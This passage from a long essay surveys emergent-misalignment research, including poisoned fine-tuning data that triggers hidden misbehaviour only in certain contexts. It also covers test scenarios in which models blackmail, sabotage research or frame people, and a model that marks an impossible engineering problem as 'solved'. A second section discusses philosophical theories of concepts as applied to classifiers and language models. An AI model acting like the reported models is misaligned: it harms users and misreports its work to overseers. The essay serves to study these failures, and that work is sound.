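Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often in the tests. DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But the researchers knew which two goals to separate. The agents had also never learned from human writing, so the experiments are stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's point about goals than for what a language model will do.

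### What insecure code teaches

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they named emergent misalignment. They took language models that normally behave well, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). The examples were 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, with no warning to the user.

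The researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. The fine-tuned models sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice. When someone asked for three philosophical thoughts, one answer included "Humans should be enslaved by AI," according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave troubling answers about 20% of the time, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*.

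*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparisons from the original study. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching a security class.

The insecure code was identical in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Without the legitimate purpose, the examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a wider one, "act like an assistant who harms people". The models apparently learned something closer to the wider one. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request can explain the insecure code without implying bad intentions.

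Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money. They also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

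Rewarding a model for bad answers, without showing it any, had a similar effect. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may activate a category the model already has. This supports Barnett's view that models learn such categories from human writing. But already having these categories also made it easy for a narrow set of examples to teach the model much wider bad behaviour.

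### What later tests found

Dubiński and colleagues showed that the earlier tests had missed some of the misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with legitimate requests, which asked for the code as material for a class. As before, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions as class material too, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

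Other training sets mixed harmful examples with good ones. In one set, a fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and had no fish. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers with and without a reminder of the harmful training examples.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
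| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful answers | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when answering in a code format |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful answers | Under 0.4% | 25.0% when answering in a code format |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for legitimate purposes | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentions a class |

The good examples had taught the models to behave well in some contexts but had not removed the bad behaviour in others. For the recipes, "harmful when fish is involved" fits the whole training set, and someone who tested the model only on other subjects would find nothing wrong. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean examples can even create such a link between context and bad behaviour where the harmful examples alone had little effect.

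Researchers still disagree about how stable emergent misalignment is. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to reverse it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but attributes most of it to a difference in the length of the answers. When the lengths were matched, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

The largest comparison suggests that the effect is real but varied. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the same subject as the training. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change. Models with the same overall rate of bad answers could behave badly in different ways, so a single category, "evil", is too simple a description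 of what all these examples teach.

Researchers also haven't settled why narrow examples have such wide effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helps predict how well-behaved its answer will be afterwards, which suggests that its earlier training matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of the harmful personas and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same material did, so training on stories about villains seems to matter less than training on answers written as a villain would give them.

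### Giving the reasons

With the insecure code, stating a purpose changed what the models learned from identical answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to use explanations deliberately. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in invented situations where the models could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time.

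They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons for resisting, which reduced the rate to about 3%. A larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

A very different set of examples worked as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In each example, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice based on Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader test of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations like those in the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone there. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, so it had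 not fully learned the category the test was meant to measure.

The explanations had to be good. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, and when the researchers skipped that step, the rate went back up to 19%. The first drafts had already come from a model told to follow the constitution, so some ethical reasoning evidently wasn't enough.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Anthropic describes a related method, in which a model reads about its intended principles before it sees examples of them. The idea is that the same examples can fit more than one principle. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*,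 models trained this way followed their intended values significantly better, even in situations the training hadn't covered.

These results come from the company's own models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work or know whether they will keep working as models improve. They also found that models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This is a small sign of the gap between knowing a set of values and adopting it, which worried Yudkowsky's colleagues.

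Stated principles also depend on categories a model has already learned. "Don't deceive people" is useful only if the model understands "deceive" roughly as people do, including in cases its writers never considered. Current models seem to have learned much of this from human writing, which may be why a few million words of explanation can do more than a much larger set of examples.

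## Does a classifier that sorts horses correctly have the concept of a horse?

A developer who tells a model not to deceive people assumes that it has the concept of deception. It isn't obvious what having a concept requires, even one as simple as "horse". A neural network trained only on photographs could label every test picture correctly while its "horse" response stood for something other than horses, such as pictures of a certain kind. Even if the response stands for exactly the right animals, the network may still lack the concept, if having a concept means being able to reason with it.

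### Horses, or horses and cows on dark nights

Some philosophers explain what a thought is about by what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the simplest version, in which thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The network's response would then stand for horses because horses cause it, through a camera.

Other things also cause the network to respond "horse". Suppose the camera photographs 1,000 animals in a field, including 100 horses and, on dark nights, ten cows, and the network responds "horse" only to those 110. The network has made ten mistakes if its response stands for horses, but none if it stands for "horse or cow on a dark night". Anyone could explain away other mistakes by adding whatever caused them to the list. Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984 (a disjunction is a list joined by "or").

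A causal theory needs a reason to prefer the first reading, because otherwise it can't account for mistakes. If a child's spots are a sign of measles in the strict sense, she has measles, but a thought can be false, just as the sentence "She has measles" can.

The developers decide what the word on the screen means by choosing the label, much as people decided that a red octagon means "stop". If Kripke and Putnam are right, the word refers to horses even if the developers couldn't define one. But the choice of label doesn't settle whether the network has the concept, because the network would work just as well with the label "category 7". Nobody assigned meanings to the thoughts in people's heads, so causal theorists want to know whether anything about the network itself makes its response stand for horses.

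### Fixing the meaning in training

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that the learning period fixes a concept's meaning. During that period, a teacher makes sure that only the right things trigger the response. Afterwards, responding to anything else is a mistake. If only horses triggered "horse" in training, a cow that triggers it later has been mistaken for a horse.

Fodor objected that nobody can say when a child has stopped learning a word. This objection does not apply to the network, whose weights stop changing at a definite moment. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a cow seen on a dark night just before training ended would also have triggered the response. The learner had therefore acquired a response to either horses or cows on dark nights, even though, by luck, no such cow appeared during training.

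A defender of Dretske could answer that someone would have labelled the cow "not horse", and training would have corrected the network. That is true, but the label depends on what the labeller had in mind, and the theory was supposed to explain meaning without appealing to someone else's thoughts. The correction would also rule out only one of the unwanted readings. Every positive example fitted "horse", "horse-looking thing" and "picture of a horse", so training on dark cows wouldn't decide between those three.

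The philosopher Robert Cummins adds in *Covariance III*, his chapter on Dretske, that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever doing it perfectly. But Dretske's learning period has to be free of errors, and a network that still mislabels 1% of its training pictures never had such a period.

### Which link depends on which

Fodor's own solution was that the wrong causes depend on the right one. Cows on dark nights trigger "horse" only because horses do, and horses would go on triggering it even if cows stopped. He called this asymmetric dependence. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, sets out the full proposal, which for horses comes to four conditions:

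1. It is a law that horses cause the response "horse".
2. Horses actually cause some of these responses.
3. Other things actually cause some of them too.
4. Wherever other things cause the response, they do so only because horses do, and the reverse isn't true.

At first sight, this account handles the case of a cow mistaken for a horse quite well. A person who learned to recognise cows in poor light would stop calling them horses but would still recognise horses. If she lost her ability to recognise horses, she would presumably stop calling cows horses too.

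In *Covariance II*, his chapter on Fodor, Cummins found a difficulty in the last step. His example used mice and shrews, but it works the same way with horses and cows. There are two ways to stop horses from triggering the response. An engineer could make the network ignore horse-like outlines, and then dark cows would no longer trigger it either. Or all horses could catch a disfiguring disease, and then dark cows, which still look the way horses used to, would go on triggering it. We get the dependence Fodor wants only if we imagine changing the network when asking about horses, but changing how cows look when asking about cows. Cummins admits that this objection isn't conclusive, but a theory that needs such careful choices doesn't explain much.

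Fodor's test also gives the awkward answer that, in a network that has seen only photographs, the response stands for horse-like pictures rather than horses. If all horses changed shape tomorrow, old pictures of them would still trigger the response. But if the network stopped responding to the old look, horses as they are now would stop triggering it too. The link from horses to the response therefore depends on the link from horse-like pictures, and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for an imaginary observer who detects dogs through a single visual pattern, but calls that case unrealistic because people can see a dog in many ways and hear it too. The network also responds to many visual patterns, but they all reach it as grids of pixels.

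The classifier that relied on the photographer's tag does worse under Fodor's theory. It linked the tag with "horse" because its training pictures of horses had the tag, so the link originally depended on horses. But Fodor required the dependence to hold now, partly because of cases like Pavlov's dogs, where a bell makes a dog salivate only because food once did. The tag can now trigger "horse" even on a picture of a car, so Fodor's theory doesn't support saying that this response means horse.

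### What the response is for

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so people could use the same tube to measure either. Which of the two it measures depends on its function. Having a function also makes error possible, because a thing can fail to perform its function.

Evolution can supply functions without a designer. Suppose some rabbits are born with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze, and these rabbits survive more often. The neurons then have the function of detecting dogs, and if a fox sets them off, they have made an error. Ruth Millikan is the best-known defender of this approach. Her critics reply that the neurons could equally have the function of detecting things that look like dogs, since freezing at those saved the same rabbits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental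 Content* mentions the standard version of this problem, a frog whose eye may be detecting flies or only small black dots. Millikan and others answer that dogs explain why the neurons spread, since look-alikes don't eat rabbits.

Training can act on the network as natural selection does on animals, since it keeps weight changes that reduce the loss. But the loss depends only on pictures and labels, so a photograph of a perfect papier-mâché horse labelled "horse" would have shaped the network exactly as a photograph of a real one did. The function the network gets from training seems to be matching labels to pictures. This is even less connected to horses than the black dots are to flies, because the frog needs to catch food to survive.

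A classifier chosen for a task is a better candidate for having the concept. Suppose a farmer tries several networks on a stable gate and keeps the one that lets in horses and shuts out cows. The farmer kept that network because of how it responded to actual animals, so it is reasonable to say that its function is to detect horses. That function comes partly from what the farmer wants, just as a thermometer's function comes partly from what its users want. People who study meaning in minds may find this unsatisfying, but the function is enough to determine when the network has misclassified an animal.

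### One route or several

Dretske returned to the problem in 1986 using the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, swimming towards magnetic north takes them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. A bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims up and dies. Its magnets might have misrepresented the direction of safe water, or correctly represented the direction of magnetic north. Dretske thought that, for a creature with only one way of detecting something, there is no fact about which of these descriptions is right.

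Scott (2001), in *The Psychological Implausibility of Naturalized Content*, illustrates the alternative with a hamburger, which a person can see, smell, taste or feel. Her hamburger response can't stand for the smell, because it also occurs when she only sees the hamburger. The hamburger is what these ways of sensing it have in common. Someone could object that the response stands for "the look or the smell or the taste". Dretske replied that an animal that keeps learning new signs of the same thing has no fixed list of signs for the response to stand for.

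The network has only one route and learns no new signs after training, so on this account it is in the same position as the bacterium. There is no definite answer to whether its response stands for horses, things that look like horses, or certain patterns of pixels.

Yet people can think about things they know only from pictures. Scott's example is Jay Leno, a former television host whom most people have seen and heard only on a screen. They are still thinking of the man rather than of "Leno on television". Having two routes, sight and sound, doesn't explain this, because both start from recordings. A likely explanation is that they know what television is, and that the people on it also exist elsewhere. Scott argues that the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Fodor either fail for cases like this or have to let one concept depend on others. This is a reason to consider what a learner can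 do with a response, as well as the response itself.

### The parrot that says "red"

Wilfrid Sellars argued in the 1950s that nobody can have just one concept, because having any of them involves knowing how it bears on others. Robert Brandom later defended the idea with the example of a parrot. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A trainer could teach a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and at no other time.
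2. Responding reliably isn't enough for having a concept. Iron reliably rusts when it is wet, but it has no concept of wetness.
3. A person who says "That's red" also knows what follows from it and what would count for or against it. The thing is coloured and isn't green, and someone who learns that it is scarlet has a reason to call it red.
4. It is this ability to reason that turns a response into the use of a concept.
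5. The parrot doesn't have the ability, so it doesn't have the concept of red.

Few people would say that iron has a concept of wetness, so the second step is fairly safe. The fourth step is more doubtful. Unlike iron, a parrot learned its response, could learn a different one, and might use the colour to find fruit. Someone could argue that these differences are enough for a simple concept, and that reasoning in words makes the concept richer.

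It is also hard to say which inferences a person needs to make to have the concept. A vet draws many conclusions from "It's a horse" that a child doesn't. If all of them mattered, the child and the vet would have different concepts, so they could never disagree about horses. If only some matter, there should be a way to pick them out, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. Brandom accepts that people's inferences differ, and thinks they understand each other by keeping track of each other's commitments.

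An image classifier with a single output fails this test as clearly as the parrot does. One with many outputs does slightly better. A network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories usually turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a higher probability for "zebra" leaves less for "sorrel". This only slightly resembles knowing that a zebra isn't a sorrel horse, because the arithmetic treats every pair of categories alike, including pairs that can appear in one picture. It doesn't reflect anything the network has learned about zebras.

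### The lame horse and the sleeping cow

Gareth Evans added a different requirement in a 1982 book. Someone who can think that one thing is *F* and that another is *G* must also be able to think that the first is *G* and the second is *F*. For example, a person who can think "This horse is lame" and "That cow is asleep" must also be able to think "This horse is asleep" and "That cow is lame". If she couldn't, Evans would say she has no separate concept of being lame, only a reaction to lame horses as a whole. He allowed an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as a lame number.

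A classifier whose only output is "horse" has nothing to combine with it. Adding more outputs isn't enough. Suppose a classifier has one output each for "horse", "cow", "lame" and "asleep". All four come on for a picture of a lame horse beside a sleeping cow, but they also come on for a sleeping horse beside a lame cow. The classifier therefore can't represent the difference between the two scenes, even though every output is correct. To meet Evans's requirement, it would need some way to attach "lame" to one animal and not the other.

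Evans's requirement may be too strict for animals. A bird might be able to think that food is under a certain leaf without being able to think everything else a person could think about that leaf. Some philosophers conclude that concepts vary in how freely they combine with others, and that Evans described those that combine most freely. A single-output classifier would still be at the opposite extreme.

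### Concepts without inferences

Fodor rejected the argument from the parrot. As Horsey (2006) describes in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, Fodor held that what a concept means depends only on lawful connections between the mind and the world, and that the concepts behind single words have no internal structure. On this view, having a concept doesn't require making any particular inference, so someone could in principle have the concept of a horse without having the concept of an animal.

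On Fodor's view, someone can have the concept of a horse without making the right inferences about horses. A man convinced that horses are cleverly made machines would get most inferences about them wrong, but when he says "Horses are machines", he is still talking about horses, and is wrong about them. If the right inferences were part of the concept, he wouldn't be thinking about horses at all, so he couldn't be wrong about them. The Columbia University text *Reference and Naturalism* explains that Fodor can hold this view because he takes a concept's meaning to be simply what it refers to.

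But Fodor's position doesn't show that the classifier has the concept of a horse. Under his theory of reference, the classifier's response would still have to refer to horses instead of pictures. He also assumed that thoughts are made of symbols that combine like words in a sentence, so he would agree with Evans that a response that can't be part of any thought isn't a concept.

Cameron Buckner is more positive about deep networks. In 2018 he argued that they show how a learner could form concepts from experience in the way empiricist philosophers described. Locke thought that people form a general idea of a triangle by leaving out the ways triangles differ. George Berkeley objected that nobody can picture a triangle that is neither equal-sided nor unequal-sided. On Buckner's account, a network doesn't need such a picture, because its layers transform an image step by step until differences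 that don't matter to the category have little effect.

Some layers in a network keep only the highest of several neighbouring scores. Suppose a filter for curved edges gives scores of 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.1 at four neighbouring places in a picture. The next layer keeps only the 0.9. If the horse moves slightly to the left, the scores become 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the highest is still 0.9. Later layers therefore get the same information wherever the edge is in that small region. Many such steps can make a network less sensitive to an animal's position, and other steps can do the same for size and pose.

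Buckner's account explains how a network can go beyond its remembered examples without anyone giving it a rule, and it fits image classifiers better than the comparison with rusting iron does. But the labels determine which differences a network learns to ignore, and if a photographer's tag predicts the label, training doesn't push the network to ignore it. Buckner also thinks that empiricists relied on faculties besides abstraction, such as memory, imagination and attention, and that engineers need to add something like them. On his view, a good image classifier has one important ingredient of a concept.

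### Models that define a word and misuse it

Besides sorting, language models can define words, draw conclusions and write sentences that combine almost anything with anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the debate, distinguishes accounts of understanding based on what a system can do from accounts that require the right internal model of the world. A system could count as understanding on the first kind of account but not on the second. One sign of this would be a model that can define a concept but doesn't use it as the definition requires.

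Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a handful of questions can rule out all the likely misunderstandings. For example, a person who wrongly thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. They call such a set of questions a keystone. In Mitchell's terms, correct answers to a keystone leave only one candidate in a person's version space. A language model may have a different hypothesis space, with wrong candidates that no person would consider, and some of these could survive the same questions. The model would then answer the keystone correctly without having the right concept, which they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages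 of Russian legend.

Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy", and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then classified examples, wrote new ones and edited existing ones for the concepts it had defined correctly. In a separate test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. The table shows how often the models went wrong.

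| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Disagreeing with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
| All models tested | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates on yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 1. The first and last columns here give half their printed figures. A forum reply, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. That is fair for those two columns, but the reply also halves the figures for writing and editing. This seems to be a mistake, since the paper describes only the classification scores in the original table as scaled.

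The reply's stronger objection is that students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, and that the study didn't give the same tasks to a human group. Mancoridis and colleagues say no human would combine a correct definition with a wrong use, but some of Lupyan's adults did so when they could define even numbers and still misclassified some. People who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme would probably fail less often than these models did when asked to write a verse that follows it, but without a human group we can't tell how large the difference is.

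The last column is the most useful for deciding whether a model has one concept or several unconnected habits. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own examples about a third of the time, so the word very likely did not mean exactly the same category when it wrote examples as when it judged them. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, almost never contradicted itself in this way but failed more than half of the editing tasks, so a model can apparently be consistent about a concept and still use it badly.

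In a further test, models wrote questions related to one they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded both those answers and some deliberately wrong ones. About 31% of the grades were wrong. This is weaker evidence about concepts, because a model could misgrade an answer because of an arithmetic error or an unclear question it had written.

### Do models group things as people do?

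Another test for a concept is to compare how models and people group many objects. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, several of them Rosch's. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers. For each of more than 40 models, Shani and colleagues used an algorithm to group the items by these lists, then scored how well the groups matched people's categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60 and beat models a hundred times its size.

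The models did much worse on typicality. If a model treats a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, its numbers for "robin" should be closer to those for "bird" than its numbers for "penguin" are. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models find the boundaries of categories but miss their inner structure.

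The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The typicality scores came from comparing the lists of numbers that represent two words, mostly taken from the models' input layers before any processing of context. Language models can reproduce people's typicality ratings when asked for them, so the information is probably in the models, though not in the distance between two words. Shani and colleagues also found that the models' own groups were more compact than human categories. This is partly a result of the method, which chooses groups to keep the spread of those same numbers small.

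Tests of models' answers give more favourable results. In an odd-one-out task, a person or a model sees three things, such as a horse, a cow and a hammer, and picks the one that differs most. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million such judgments from models and worked out which dimensions would explain them. They found stable groups of objects that resemble people's, and similarities with patterns of brain activity. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared over 450,000 human choices with those implied by models' internal representations.

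Sorting objects as people do in one task doesn't show that a model uses the same concept in other tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested this with three tasks: listing an object's features, picking the odd one out, and rating pairs for similarity. People's answers implied much the same arrangement of objects in every task, but the models' answers did not. The arrangement based on the models' feature lists explained 78–89% of the variation in people's arrangements, while the one based on their pair ratings explained only 14–51%. These were early models, and I know of no reason to expect the same gap in current ones, but comparing answers across tasks is a better test of a shared concept than using any one task alone.

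Learning from text may also leave out part of a concept. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The models' ratings were close to people's on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, and less close on features that do. A model trained only on text might therefore capture what horses cost and what people used them for better than what it is like to touch or ride one. A person who has never been near a horse is in a similar position, and few people would say she lacks the concept.

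### Newer models

The seven models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Published studies commonly test models that lag behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the models in 12,526 published papers with the best available at the time, and found that the gap on a capability index grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026.

Some studies from 2026 still find knowledge that models don't use reliably. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models detect technical terms used in the wrong context, but judge definitions unreliably and sometimes reject correct ones. This is nearly the reverse of the potemkin pattern. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on problems about competition between firms in different locations. GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle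 in 18.5–33.3% of cases, depending on the instructions, and applied it correctly in at most 3.7%. GPT-5-mini applied it correctly in 7.4–25.9%. Both models are small, and there may have been only 27 problems, since the percentages are all multiples of one twenty-seventh.

The best evidence on strong models comes from engineering. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In some, the load was more than the beam could carry, so one of the requested quantities didn't exist and the correct response was "cannot solve". Others asked only for the greatest possible load or speed.

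| Model | Limits calculated closely enough (of 10) | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 1 |

Opus 5 could calculate the limit but accepted nearly all the impossible beams. In one case, where the load was 30% too high, Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the point of collapse, then gave the missing quantity anyway and reported the problem as "solved". When Yang and Wang asked only whether a design was feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs in a new set and none of the possible ones.

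The format explains some of this, because three of the four quantities requested for each beam still had valid answers and a single label had to cover all four. The study also concerned beams rather than horses, and it didn't test whether models apply a concept the way they define it. But the results show that a model can make the right judgment when asked for it directly and ignore it in a larger task. Not all language models do this. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in the two main sets of problems, with no false alarms.

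A strong language model therefore meets much of the standard set in the parrot argument. It can explain what follows from something being a horse, what would count against it, and why a zebra isn't one. It can also represent the lame horse and the sleeping cow separately, at least in words, which is most of what Evans asked for. Models have more trouble with combinations that contradict a category's usual features, and some gave a five-legged dog four legs. But Evans required only that a thinker be able to form such a thought, not that it get the thought right every time.

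The meaning of the model's word "horse" is less certain. A model that has learned from both pictures and text has at least two routes to horses, and a user can teach it a new sign for them within a conversation, so Dretske's reason for denying the bacterium a definite meaning doesn't apply to it. Its text also came from people who had seen horses and were writing about them, much as most people's knowledge of Jay Leno came from broadcasts of him. Fodor's test is harder to apply because it requires knowing which of the many links between things and the model's word would survive if others broke.

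Brandom would also require a speaker to treat what she says as a commitment and give it up if she can't defend it. Opus 5 failed to do this when it wrote that a beam would collapse and then marked the problem as solved. Opus 5.5 did what the commitment required on the same beams, but the dispute about the parrot applies here too, because Opus 5.5 could have been holding itself to a commitment or could have only learned which label goes with such a calculation.
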